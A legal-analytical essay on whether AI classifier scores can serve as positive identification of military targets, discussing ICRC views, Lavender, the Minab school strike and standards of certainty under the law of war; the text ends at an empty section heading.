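Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks how anyone can compare machine errors with human errors without statistics on the human side. This is a problem for the argument, because nobody can show that the machine's error rate is lower than the tired analyst's if nobody has measured the analyst's. Heller answers that psychological studies and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy give some indication. But shooting accuracy measures whether soldiers hit what they aim at, not whether they aim at the right person. Trabucco and Heller themselves wrote that nobody had systematically compared machine and human errors. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, denies that one can directly compare a machine's reliability at a task with a person's, because reliability also depends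 on who is using the system and where.

Opponents also doubt that test results will hold in battle. Bo warns that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not show how a model will perform in new circumstances. Schwarz and Renic object in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that developers often test systems on limited, synthetic or inappropriate data. Heller replies that no training can prepare soldiers for every situation either. Even if an error rate were reliable, states have not agreed on how many errors are acceptable.

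Bo also rejects treating the machine and the person as competitors. Armed forces mostly combine the two, so she thinks the relevant errors are those of the whole system, which includes the people who label its data and the officers who rely on its proposals.

The most basic dispute is whether identification is classification at all. Bo argues that distinction requires judgements about context and value that go beyond recognising objects. Heller objects that critics assert this without explaining why it is always true. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) takes no position on whether autonomous weapons can outperform people, because its argument is meant to apply either way. Critics who make arguments like these could accept every figure in the table and still deny that the classifier had identified anything.

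## The view that identification is a judgement about legal status

On this view, even a classifier that never made a mistake would not identify a target, because whether forces may attack something is a legal conclusion. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, comes close to this view in a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC accepts that machines can do certain technical tasks, but holds that deciding whether an object is a military objective takes human judgement of the particular context, and that nobody can delegate this judgement to a machine. The paper covers autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems, so some of its objections don't apply when an officer is looking at one proposed target on a screen, though its account of what makes a target lawful applies to both kinds of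 system.

Four separate arguments support the view, and they differ in how much they prove.

### A correct label and an unlawful attack

Suppose a classifier labels a man on a hillside an "enemy soldier" with a score of 99%. The label is right, since he belongs to the enemy's army and is wearing its uniform. But he has thrown down his rifle and raised his hands, so attacking him would be unlawful. Training the classifier on more pictures of uniforms would not help, because it already recognized the uniform correctly.

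An army ambulance with a red cross on its side creates the same problem. "Enemy military vehicle" is a correct label, but the law protects the ambulance as a medical vehicle. A system that labels it "ambulance" and rules out an attack can also be wrong, because the ambulance can lose its protection if the army uses it to carry mortar shells. A system also can't rely on the red cross alone, because the emblem makes the protection visible but does not create it. An ambulance whose crew have covered the cross to hide from aircraft is still a medical vehicle.

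The ICRC traces this gap to the legal definitions, which call for judgements about context and values and "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". It gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. He remains protected if he wants to sell them for himself. If he is taking them to help the other side, he is directly participating in hostilities and forces may attack him while he does so, even though a camera could record the same theft in both cases.

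Face recognition shows even more clearly that identity and legal status are different. Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025), in *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, argue that no rule of the law of war forbids the technology. They also point out that when a civilian joins the fighting only sporadically, only conduct matters, not identity. A false match can even lead to a lawful attack, if the software mistakes another fighter for a wanted commander.

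The strongest case for treating a classifier's match as positive identification is an operation against a named individual, which assumes from the start that this person is a lawful target. Once someone has settled that, the main remaining task is to recognise the face, and a reliable match could do that. This is positive identification in the sense of finding the intended person, but it does not help establish that forces may attack her.

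Supporters of confidence scores can reply that a model could learn legal status as well. Developers could add categories such as "soldier surrendering" or "vehicle with a medical emblem". They could also train a model on thousands of recorded scenes that military lawyers have labelled "lawful to attack" or "not lawful to attack". Rosenzweig and Pacholska think future systems might recognise behaviour that amounts to direct participation in hostilities. This is a good reply where the facts that decide status are visible, as when a man is firing a machine gun at a patrol.

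The score would then estimate how likely those lawyers were to call the scene lawful. Lawyers disagree about direct participation, which Rosenzweig and Pacholska describe as perhaps one of the most controversial concepts in the field. Two states could train systems that gave opposite answers about the same lorry driver, each with a score of 98%. Labelling also wouldn't reveal the weapons thief's motive, because the motive isn't visible in the picture. A human observer can't see it either, but an officer who knows what is missing can look for other evidence or hold fire.

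The ICRC itself would allow machine recognition where a target's legal status is stable. It considers the status of tanks, fighter jets, warships and military radars less dependent on context than that of other targets, and it recommends a treaty that would limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature rather than ban them all. A person would judge in advance that everything in the category was a lawful target in that area and period, and the machine would then find individual targets. The ICRC can say that a human made the legal judgement. Those who accept a confidence score as identification can answer that the machine still picked out the individual ship, so here the two sides mostly disagree about which step to call identification.

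### When status changes

A correct label can also go out of date, for example when an army returns a civilian vehicle it had requisitioned to take soldiers to the front. The ICRC explains that before activating an autonomous weapon, the commander has to allow for such changes in every strike it might carry out. An officer using a decision-support system has an easier task, because she can check the particular target just before the attack.

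A person's status can change within seconds. Heller argues that surrender is a visible act, which suggests that a camera could detect it, but the ICRC notes that states have not agreed on a single way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to negotiate. A soldier laying down a weapon to raise his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to get treatment.

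The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that large-scale use of weapons that can't recognise surrender or severe wounds might violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC repeated this warning in a working paper in August 2026. Its claim that only humans can reliably read such gestures is based on examples rather than test results, and soldiers misread gestures too.

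Buildings usually change more slowly, but their old labels can last for years. The outdated American record of the school in Minab, Iran, had probably been correct once, because the building was reportedly once the command headquarters of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes satellite images showing that, by 2016, walls and three gated entrances separated the school from the compound. Images from 2017 and 2018 show grounds painted like those of other schools in the area. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database.

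The strike on 28 February 2026 killed more than 150 people, including about 120 schoolchildren, according to Iranian officials. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces were responsible. It said that their failure to update the database and confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. Human Rights Watch also applied the legal test to the moment of the strike, noting that nobody had put forward evidence that there was a military objective in or near the school grounds at that time. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by mid-October, when The Straits Times published *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

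None of these accounts shows that a classifier mislabelled the school. People made the original record and failed to correct it, though The Free Press Journal reports that some staff expected Maven, the Pentagon's AI platform for combining intelligence, to detect outdated information. Minab is strong evidence that a label needs a fresh check before an attack, but it gives little reason to think that people notice change better than machines do. A program that compared new satellite images with old ones might have flagged the walls and the playground by 2018, and could repeat the comparison at thousands of sites that analysts have no time to revisit.

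The argument from time is therefore strong against relying on old scores, or on new scores calculated from old data. It is much weaker against a score based on what a camera is recording now, unless the person's status has changed without any visible sign. For example, a man who left an armed group last month may still live in the same house and phone the same friends. Rosenzweig and Pacholska warn that face recognition could blur the distinction between people who still pose a threat and people who only did so in the past. Attacking people who no longer pose a threat would be punishment, which the law of war does not permit.

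### Group statistics and one person

Courts have long had trouble with evidence that concerns a group rather than the person in front of them. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published a puzzle in 1977 in which 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers sue one spectator, about whom nothing else is known. The chance that he sneaked in is 50.1%, and civil courts generally ask only whether a claim is more likely than not. Yet most people think he should win, because the same evidence would make all 1,000 spectators liable, including the 499 who paid.

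A military example with a higher probability is just as uncomfortable. Suppose 100 men leave a compound after a meeting, and the attackers know that 95 are fighters and five are labourers who carried in the food. The men look alike, so when a drone crew pick out one of them on the road, there is a 95% chance that he is a fighter. Elsewhere, an observer reports that a man is firing a mortar, and such reports are right 95% of the time.

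The percentages are the same, but only the observer's evidence depends on what the particular man is doing. The crew would still calculate 95% if the man on the road were a labourer, whereas the observer would probably not have reported a mortar if the other man were digging a well. The crew's reasoning would also allow them to attack all 100 men one at a time, which would certainly kill five civilians. The labourers could not protect themselves by staying out of the fighting, though the rule of distinction is supposed to let them do so.

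Critics argue that a classifier's score is evidence of the first kind, because it depends on how similar inputs were labelled in training. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) imagines a system that searches for an enemy commander's collaborators using social media, photographs, intercepted messages and the places people visit. It could select someone who went to the same school as a fighter or shares an acquaintance with one. She also suggests that after fighters misuse one ambulance, a system might treat all ambulances as targets. This second example is less convincing technically, since one example among thousands would rarely change a trained model so much. But a person or machine that did reason this way would be ignoring the status of the other ambulances.

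Human judgement relies on generalisations too, such as what mortars usually look like and who usually wears a uniform. Courts accept DNA matches even though their weight comes from statistics about how rare a genetic profile is. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify the particular target, but it does not bar them from using statistics to help.

The comparison with the 100 men also understates the evidence many classifiers provide. If the man on the screen were carrying a ladder instead of a mortar tube, a competent image classifier would probably produce a lower score. The score is therefore evidence about this man in particular, but only on matters the camera can record. On other matters, such as who now owns an army truck, it gives the crew no more information than the group figure does.

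A useful test is therefore whether the score would have been different if the target had been a civilian. A score for "person firing a weapon" may well pass. A score based on a man's relatives and phone contacts, which are only proxies, will often fail, because a fighter's civilian brother may have the same relatives and most of the same contacts.

### Giving reasons and answering for them

The remaining argument concerns who is accountable for the finding. The ICRC points out that the Protocol assigns its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon" an attack, who can only be people. They must determine whether the attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement. The ICRC likens using an autonomous weapon to firing blind when its users can't understand, predict or explain its output.

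Suppose an inquiry asks an officer why she attacked the truck. If she answers that the classifier's score was 97%, the investigators can examine the software but learn nothing about the truck. They could check her answer if she said that her team had watched soldiers load the truck with shells and then kept it in view. More importantly, a colleague could have challenged that account before the attack by asking whether the team had lost sight of the truck in the tunnel.

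Viveros Álvarez worries that armed forces will avoid accountability for civilian deaths by saying they believed the system was reliable. This problem remains even if a soldier gives the final order. Rosenzweig and Pacholska compare two cases. In the first, a drone's software matches a face and a unit attacks immediately. In the second, the drone makes the match and attacks by itself. They see no legal difference between the two if the unit does nothing further to confirm the match.

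One reply is that the reasons people give are less trustworthy than they sound. Psychologists have found that people often sincerely explain their choices by citing factors that had little influence on them, and someone who has just killed a civilian has a strong motive to find a good explanation. The soldiers in Afghanistan who mistook girls cutting grass for armed men could have given reasons too. This objection is strongest against explanations given afterwards and weaker against reasons an officer writes down before the attack, because others can test those against the evidence whatever her real motives were.

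Another reply is that a person can be held responsible for trusting an instrument. A commander who uses a system that was not adequately tested, or uses it in conditions for which it was not tested, has made a decision that investigators can examine. Rosenzweig and Pacholska go further and argue that once face recognition outperforms people even in poor field conditions, there will be no logical reason to prefer human confirmation. They put human accuracy at 97.53%, but that figure comes from a 2017 news item about a company's software and is a weak guide to what soldiers can do in combat. By their account, software can exceed 99% accuracy with ideal photographs, but its error rate can reach 20% or more with poor ones.

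If software did pass that test, someone would still have to answer for the attack, but that person's reasons could include a score. Suppose an officer explains that a system labelled a ship an enemy warship with a score of 97%, that testers had tried the system in similar waters, and that the crew had not lowered their flag in surrender. Others can check her account, which includes the score.

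## The view that the machine proposes and a person identifies

The Israeli and American militaries say publicly that software provides leads and a person identifies the target. An officer who cites a score among her reasons for an attack is doing roughly what they officially expect. How well this protects civilians depends on what she does with the lead, because merely agreeing with the software adds her approval but no new information.

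### What the two militaries say

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gives the more detailed account in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026. The IDF says that a trained analyst always identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. To help the analyst, a program called Habsora, Hebrew for "the gospel", suggests buildings and other objects that may have links to an armed group, and another called Lavender organises and connects information about members of armed groups in Gaza. The analyst must independently examine the basis of a Habsora suggestion, and a person's inclusion in Lavender is not enough to identify him as a lawful target. Neither tool can be the sole basis for choosing a target, "regardless of how accurate they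 are".

That phrase rules out the argument from tested error rates. An analyst would still have to make the identification even if tests showed that Lavender was right more often than analysts, and the IDF does not explain why.

In U.S. Central Command's video about the war with Iran, *CENTCOM Commander Provides Update on Operation Epic Fury* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. A spokesperson for his command said that AI tools help analysts narrow down what to look at but do not "make targeting decisions", according to Jewish World Review. President Trump has also said that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026).

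Cooper's promise covers less than the IDF's, because a commander can make the final decision to shoot while accepting the identification on a screen without checking it. The IDF spokesperson's wording comes closer to a promise about identification, but it does not specify who must establish that the target is lawful, or how.

The speed of targeting also makes it hard to assess the promise that a person makes the identification. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a congressional subcommittee, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credited two software platforms with helping American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks and with cutting targeting times "from days into seconds". He did not say which part of the process now takes seconds. An analyst who spends an hour on a truck that software found in seconds may well be identifying it herself, but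 if her approval also takes seconds, she has no time to look for anything new. Defense One (2026) argued that the Minab school strike showed targeting moving faster than people could validate it, although Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in March that nobody had confirmed whether AI played any part in that strike.

### The case for treating a score as a lead

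An anonymous phone call can give the police good reason to watch a house but not to arrest anyone in it. A target suggestion can work the same way. Even a weak lead is worth having if following it takes only an analyst's time, so a force can set a low threshold, miss fewer real targets and rely on analysts to reject the mistakes.

Software can also find things that people would overlook. The IDF collects more satellite images, intercepted calls, informants' reports and captured documents than any analyst could review. A program that connects them might find a forgotten message showing that a suspect left the armed group last year, which would protect him. The IDF says its tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error, but it gives no error rates for analysts working with or without the tools.

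The division of labour also suits the strengths of the machine and the person. Stanley recalls analysts spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, which is tiring work that a classifier can do continuously. The analyst can then spend her time on questions she cannot answer from the video, such as who owns a truck. This is a strong case, provided she does so.

### Wolf's steps from a legal category to an attack

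Before a name reaches an analyst, other people have made several decisions that affect whether it belongs there. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf 2025, Israel Law Review) separates these decisions into steps and shows how a mistake at any of them could lead to an attack on a civilian.

The process starts with legal qualification, in which people decide who or what counts as a lawful target. They may do this for a whole class, such as all active members of an armed group who are not *hors de combat*. If they wrongly include the clerks of a ministry that the group runs, an attack on a clerk will be unlawful even if a perfect classifier finds him and a careful analyst correctly confirms that he is a clerk. Wolf found few signs that states plan to use AI for this step as they do for later ones.

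The force then chooses a method for sorting individuals into targets and non-targets. Soldiers could judge the people they meet, analysts could work through files, or software could propose names for analysts to check. If working through files produced fewer mistakes, that method would spare civilians, but the same number of analysts would get through fewer names. Wolf adds that software is not inherently less accurate than the other methods.

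Somebody also has to choose the features by which the method will recognise a target. During classification, the software applies those features and an operator confirms or rejects the result. The software can malfunction, and the operator can fail to notice a mistake.

If nobody knows where the selected person is, the force must also choose a method and features for finding him, and then identify him. It might look for his face on a camera or for the signal from his phone. But his brother may be carrying the phone, and a face match has its own threshold. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, explains that face recognition gives only a probability that two images show the same person, never a definite yes or no.

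Wolf points out that ordinary targeting usually needs either classification or identification, but not both. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform can classify him without learning his name. A unit hunting a particular commander, whose status others have already settled, only has to recognise him. A system that picks people from a database and then searches for them needs both, so an attack can kill the wrong man even if everyone the system picked is a lawful target.

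### Verification at every step

Wolf argues that the Protocol's duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to all of these steps. He imagines a force that studies a factory carefully and correctly concludes that it is a military objective, then orders its pilots to bomb from so high up that they can't tell it from civilian factories nearby. If the duty covered only the legal finding, the force would have met it even if its pilots carelessly bombed the wrong factory. He also cites NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, in which the attackers mistook the embassy for another building rather than misjudging its legal status.

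A precaution's military drawbacks count in deciding whether it is "feasible". Wolf reads the duty as requiring a precaution when its benefit to civilians outweighs those drawbacks. Suppose a better set of features would halve the mistakes but take longer to compute. If two in ten selections are wrong, halving the mistakes saves many civilians, and the delay may well be worth it. The same delay brings a much smaller benefit if only one in 100 is wrong. Military drawbacks do not excuse a method that falls below the law's minimum, though. If the proportion of mistakes is extremely high and operators do not correct them, using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

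Israel and some of its defenders answer criticism of its software by saying that people verify targets at later stages, as they would without AI. Wolf agrees that people remain essential, but on his reading, a conscientious final review does not excuse poorly chosen features if the force could feasibly have chosen better ones.

### Proxy features and the choice of a threshold

A classifier can look for the fact that makes a person or object a lawful target, or for a proxy, such as the green paint on an army truck. If the law permits attacking people because they are carrying ammunition for an armed group, a system that detects them carrying it is using the legally decisive fact. A uniform is only a proxy for belonging to the enemy's forces, but it is a reliable one in wars where soldiers have to wear uniforms and few other people do.

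Where fighters wear no uniform, developers can combine many weaker proxies for being a fighter. Wolf takes three examples from press reports on Israel: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. All three have innocent explanations, especially in a war that forces families to move repeatedly and leaves their belongings broken or lost.

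Combining signs can still help. In Wolf's invented example, someone who shows all ten signs has a 90% chance of being a target. With nine signs the chance falls to 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it may be 70%. Other signs count against membership. If the armed group has no known female members, learning that the person is a woman might reduce the chance to 0.1%.

The force must then decide how many signs are enough. Wolf imagines a system in which 99% of the people who show every sign are targets, but only half of the targets show every sign. If the force requires every sign, about one in 100 of its selections will be wrong and it will miss half the targets. If it accepts people who show 90% of the signs, it will find more targets but also select more civilians. Wolf calls the one-in-100 share of wrong selections a "rate of false positives", but statisticians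 normally use that term for the share of all civilians whom a system wrongly selects.

Relaxing the demand can add names that are wrong more often than the list as a whole. Suppose, as an invented example, that the area contains 1,000 fighters. Under the strict rule, the system selects about 505 people, including 5 civilians. If a looser rule finds 800 of the fighters but one selection in ten is wrong, the system selects about 889 people, including 89 civilians. Loosening the rule added 300 fighters and 84 civilians, so more than one in five of the added names is wrong. A commander told only that the list is 90% accurate would not know this.

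Testing can't settle which rule is right, because a commander has to weigh missed fighters against endangered civilians. The answer also depends on how many mistakes the analysts reviewing the results catch. The looser rule leaves nine of the 89 civilians in danger if analysts catch 80 of the mistakes, but 79 if they catch ten. A commander who lowers the threshold because analysts will check the results is therefore making an assumption about how many mistakes they will catch.

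### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The best-known account of such a system is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation of Lavender, published in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Its sources, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and then rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100. They said that people who scored above a threshold became potential targets.

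Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, describe the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give a model examples of people they believe to be members and data on many people whose status they don't know, rather than a set of confirmed civilians. The model's results then depend heavily on who is in the first group. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts, reports a claim that the training data included civil defence workers. If so, the system may have learned to find some of the people the law protects, and a mistake in Wolf's first step would have carried into the later ones.

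Lavender reportedly flagged about 37,000 people in the first six weeks of the war. According to Ynet's summary of the officers' claims, an intelligence unit checked a random sample and concluded that the system was 90% accurate, and the IDF then approved its extensive use. If that figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. But the figure's reliability depends on how the unit decided who in the sample was a member, which the press accounts don't explain. The figure also concerns only membership, so it doesn't show how many people had left the group, or whether the people who died in the strikes were those on the list.

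"Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracked selected people and alerted officers when they arrived home, where they would then be attacked. In Wolf's terms, it belongs to the final step of identifying and locating a target. He notes that no public description of its sensors is detailed enough to show whether it confirmed who had come home or only located a phone. Attacking people at home also endangers their families, which raises the separate legal duty to minimise harm to civilians near a target.

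The IDF rejects much of this. Its fullest early answer is its April 2024 statement to The Guardian. The table compares that statement and the IDF's later account with the officers' claims.

| Question | Officers' claims in the press | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A system that rates how likely each resident is to be a militant | A database that cross-references existing intelligence; the IDF denies using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist |
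| What does its output mean? | Anyone above the threshold becomes a potential target | It is not a list of people whom forces may attack |
| What does a person check? | Often only that the target is male, in about 20 seconds | Whether the target meets the legal definition, through an independent examination |
| How accurate is it? | About 90% | No figure, though the IDF says its tools reduce errors |
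| Did Israel seek out targets at home? | Yes, with the help of "Where's Daddy?" | It rejects the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes |

Some of the IDF's claims could be true alongside the officers', because the IDF describes its rules and the officers describe what they did in the war's first weeks. Officers may have ignored a rule that was formally in force. But in the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, +972 reports that the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to check the reasons or the raw intelligence. If that is right, the army had suspended its own requirement. The two accounts also directly contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts membership, since a rating of how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction.

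Andersin cites a 2023 account, from before the dispute, in which the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, said his unit could find "dangerous" people by starting from a list of individuals entered into a system. This makes the IDF's denial harder to accept as a statement about all its software, but it doesn't show that the system was Lavender or that analysts skipped their checks. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce more targets.

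Evidence published since then has not settled the matter. In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel. According to WBOI's review, *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), the film describes "Where's Daddy?" as using children's words to confirm that their fathers were at home. Those words might be better evidence of who was in the house than a phone's location, but the attackers would also know from them that a child was there.

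The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* argues that the film shows no independent verification of the testimony, and that the 24 witnesses don't corroborate one another because they mostly discuss different subjects. Abraham replied that Guardian editors had access to the raw material and that the filmmakers had verified the witnesses' identities and the cases, according to The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026). Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reports that the IDF again denied letting AI select targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded in 2024 that nobody could fully assess the reports without access to the IDF's systems. That still seems right, because an outsider would need the system's records to decide between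 these accounts.

### What a reviewer has to add

Suppose an analyst approves a man as a target because of his high score, with no other evidence. Her approval may make her responsible for the attack, but calling it a positive identification means accepting that a score can identify a target. The official position requires her to do more than rely on the score.

Wolf describes two ways a reviewer can check a machine's proposal. The first is a plausibility test, in which the reviewer looks at the proposal and some of the data behind it and judges whether it seems right. How well this works probably depends on the reviewer's time, training and fatigue, and on whether they can understand the system. The test is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's proposals too much. The second way is to check the proposal against a feature that the software has not used.

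If Lavender did not already use sex as a feature, the reported check that a target was male is of this second kind. Officers assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake because they knew of no female operatives. But the check can't identify men the system wrongly selected. If a hypothetical 200 of the 3,700 mistaken selections were women, removing them would reduce the share of mistakes only from 10% to about 9.5%.

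Lack of time may not fully explain such a cursory check. One officer, quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human". At that pace, even 60 targets would take only 20 minutes. He may have had plenty of other work, but his account is also consistent with the army not requiring a more thorough check.

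A more useful check would bring in evidence about the man's status that the rating leaves out. Suppose Lavender rated him highly because he had changed phones and shared a WhatsApp group with a fighter. An analyst who finds the same two facts suspicious has repeated the machine's inference, and if she treats them as further support for the rating, she counts them twice. An intercepted call in which he takes orders from a company commander would be new evidence. So would the group's messages, if the software had registered only his membership. They might show that the members were arranging water deliveries for their street.

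How much new evidence she needs is less clear. Under a strict standard, she would have to be able to justify the identification without the score. This fits treating the score as a lead, since police who receive an anonymous call must eventually have a case that does not depend on it. It also means that even a very accurate system's score would carry no weight in the final finding, which supporters of tested scores would call a waste of good evidence. A looser standard would let her combine the score with other evidence, as long as that evidence was strong enough to have changed her answer. The IDF's ban on using a tool as the "sole basis" is compatible with either standard. Read literally, the ban would allow an identification based on a score plus a check that the target is male, but the IDF also requires an independent examination, which such a check would not satisfy.

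Under either standard, she also has to cover what the software did not assess. She needs to know that the class of targets is lawful, or that someone competent has established this, and that the man still belongs to it. Before the attack, somebody must confirm that the person in the house is the man on the list and that he has not surrendered. Several people can share this work, but each may assume that someone else did it. An analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander could then all approve a target that nobody has examined beyond its score.

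It would also help to know how often reviewers reject the software's suggestions, which the IDF does not state for its analysts. A high approval rate could mean that the software is very accurate or that reviewers are not checking the suggestions, and only the reasons they recorded could show which.

In one American case, the military could not establish whether software had been involved. Airwars investigated a strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car when it was hit. The American military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that machine learning helped identify targets for that night's strikes, which hit more than 85 targets. When Airwars asked about this strike, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI in the targeting process,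 then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the officer had described. Al-Rawi may have been a bystander rather than a victim of mistaken identity, so his death is not evidence that a classifier failed. But investigators can't work out what the people who approved a target added without knowing whether software proposed it.

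## How certain an attacker must be, and whether that can be a number

An analyst who has made every check she can will often still have some doubt about a target. No treaty sets a numerical limit on that doubt. States, judges and the Pentagon have instead used various phrases to describe how certain an attacker must be. Some of these standards are law, and others are policies that a government can change at will.

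### Doubt, substantial doubt and reasonable belief

Additional Protocol I protects a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". Schmitt and Schauss do not read this literally, as a ban on attacking whenever any doubt remains, because states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. During the drafting, Australia proposed presuming that a person was a civilian until his status was otherwise established. Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted the presumption to last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act. The conference adopted neither proposal and left the degree of doubt open. A commentary by three of the participants, Bothe, Partsch and Solf, gives only a minimum standard. Attackers must act honestly on the information they have, and speculation is not enough.

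Under Britain's declarations of 28 January 1998, published in *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998), the rule on persons whose status is in doubt applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available. The rule also does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve his military situation. This legal position records only how one state understands its own obligations.

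The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal (ICTY) used a standard of reasonable belief in its judgement of 5 December 2003 against Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo (*Case No. IT-98-29-T*). The judges held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information available to him, that the person is a combatant. They applied the same standard of reasonable belief to houses, schools and other objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes. Lawyers often express this standard by asking what a reasonable commander would have done.

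The two best-known American phrases, "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty", come from policy. "Reasonable certainty" appeared on the card that troops carried in Iraq. Schmitt and Schauss think the term "positive identification" has misled people, because "positive" suggests a fixed level of certainty that the law does not contain. They don't think the term's wide use by American and allied forces shows that the law requires such a level. "Near certainty" comes from a White House policy on counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. The policy required near certainty about the target and near certainty that no non-combatant would be hurt. The second requirement went well beyond the law of war, which permits incidental civilian deaths if they are not excessive.

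| Standard | Source and date | Law or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Additional Protocol I, 1977 | Treaty law |
| Substantial doubt | British declaration, 28 January 1998 | One state's reading of treaty law |
| Reasonable belief | Galić judgement, 5 December 2003 | A court's reading of the law, in a criminal trial |
| Reasonable certainty | American card for Iraq, 31 January 2003 | Policy, issued as a military order |
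| Near certainty | White House counterterrorism policy, 23 May 2013 | Policy |

A soldier who fired with less than reasonable certainty disobeyed an order, but did not necessarily break the law of war.

### The American manual changes its mind

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* provides legal guidance for the whole Defense Department, though it does not necessarily reflect the views of the rest of the government. Its December 2016 edition stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The department's lawyers argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. Many academics called the manual's position a plain error, and members of Congress pressed the department to correct it. In March 2022 the department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, promised a House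 committee that she would review the passage.

Under the July 2023 update to the DoD Law of War Manual, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Krass described this as a legal duty in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (Articles of War, 2023).

The manual's new text still sets no numerical level of certainty. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) reports that the department rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof". A commander needs an honest and genuine belief that the target is a military objective. He may attack despite some doubt if he has judged the available information in good faith and taken feasible precautions to verify the target. Mere speculation is not enough, and the manual gives the example of an attacker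 who knows only that a man is of military age. A program that scored people on age and sex alone would therefore not meet this standard, whatever score it required.

Michael Meier, a senior civilian adviser to the Army on the law of war, welcomed the change in a post for the Lieber Institute. He argued that it brought the department into line with its closest allies and described what American forces already did, since an Army and Marine handbook told troops to treat people and objects as civilian when their status was in doubt.

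Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, replied in the same Lieber Institute series that "presumption" was a misnomer. They noted that the Protocol's drafters had replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the rule on persons, which suggested that they meant something less formal than a legal presumption. The Protocol's rule also applies only when there is doubt, whereas under the manual, soldiers seemingly must regard everyone and everything as civilian until information shows otherwise. Nasu and Watts considered it unsettled whether customary law requires any presumption, and asked whether the new wording would make troops hesitate. Dunlap (2023), in *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters*, argued that the change could endanger both civilians and troops.

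The argument from the drafters' choice of word is weak. Schmitt and Schauss explain that the delegates changed the word to avoid a clash with a separate presumption about prisoners of war, and Bothe, Partsch and Solf wrote that the change did not affect the meaning. The complaint about scope is stronger. The lawyer Bill Boothby, also writing for the Lieber Institute, agreed that the sentence could confuse the definition of a civilian with the rule for doubtful cases.

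The Protocol and the manual probably differ little in practice. If a patrol knows nothing about a man, it has reason to doubt that he is a fighter, so both protect him. If he is in enemy uniform and firing at the patrol, neither protects him. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, also expected the revision to have little effect, and thought it would cause confusion about how to apply it.

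### Changes in 2025 and 2026

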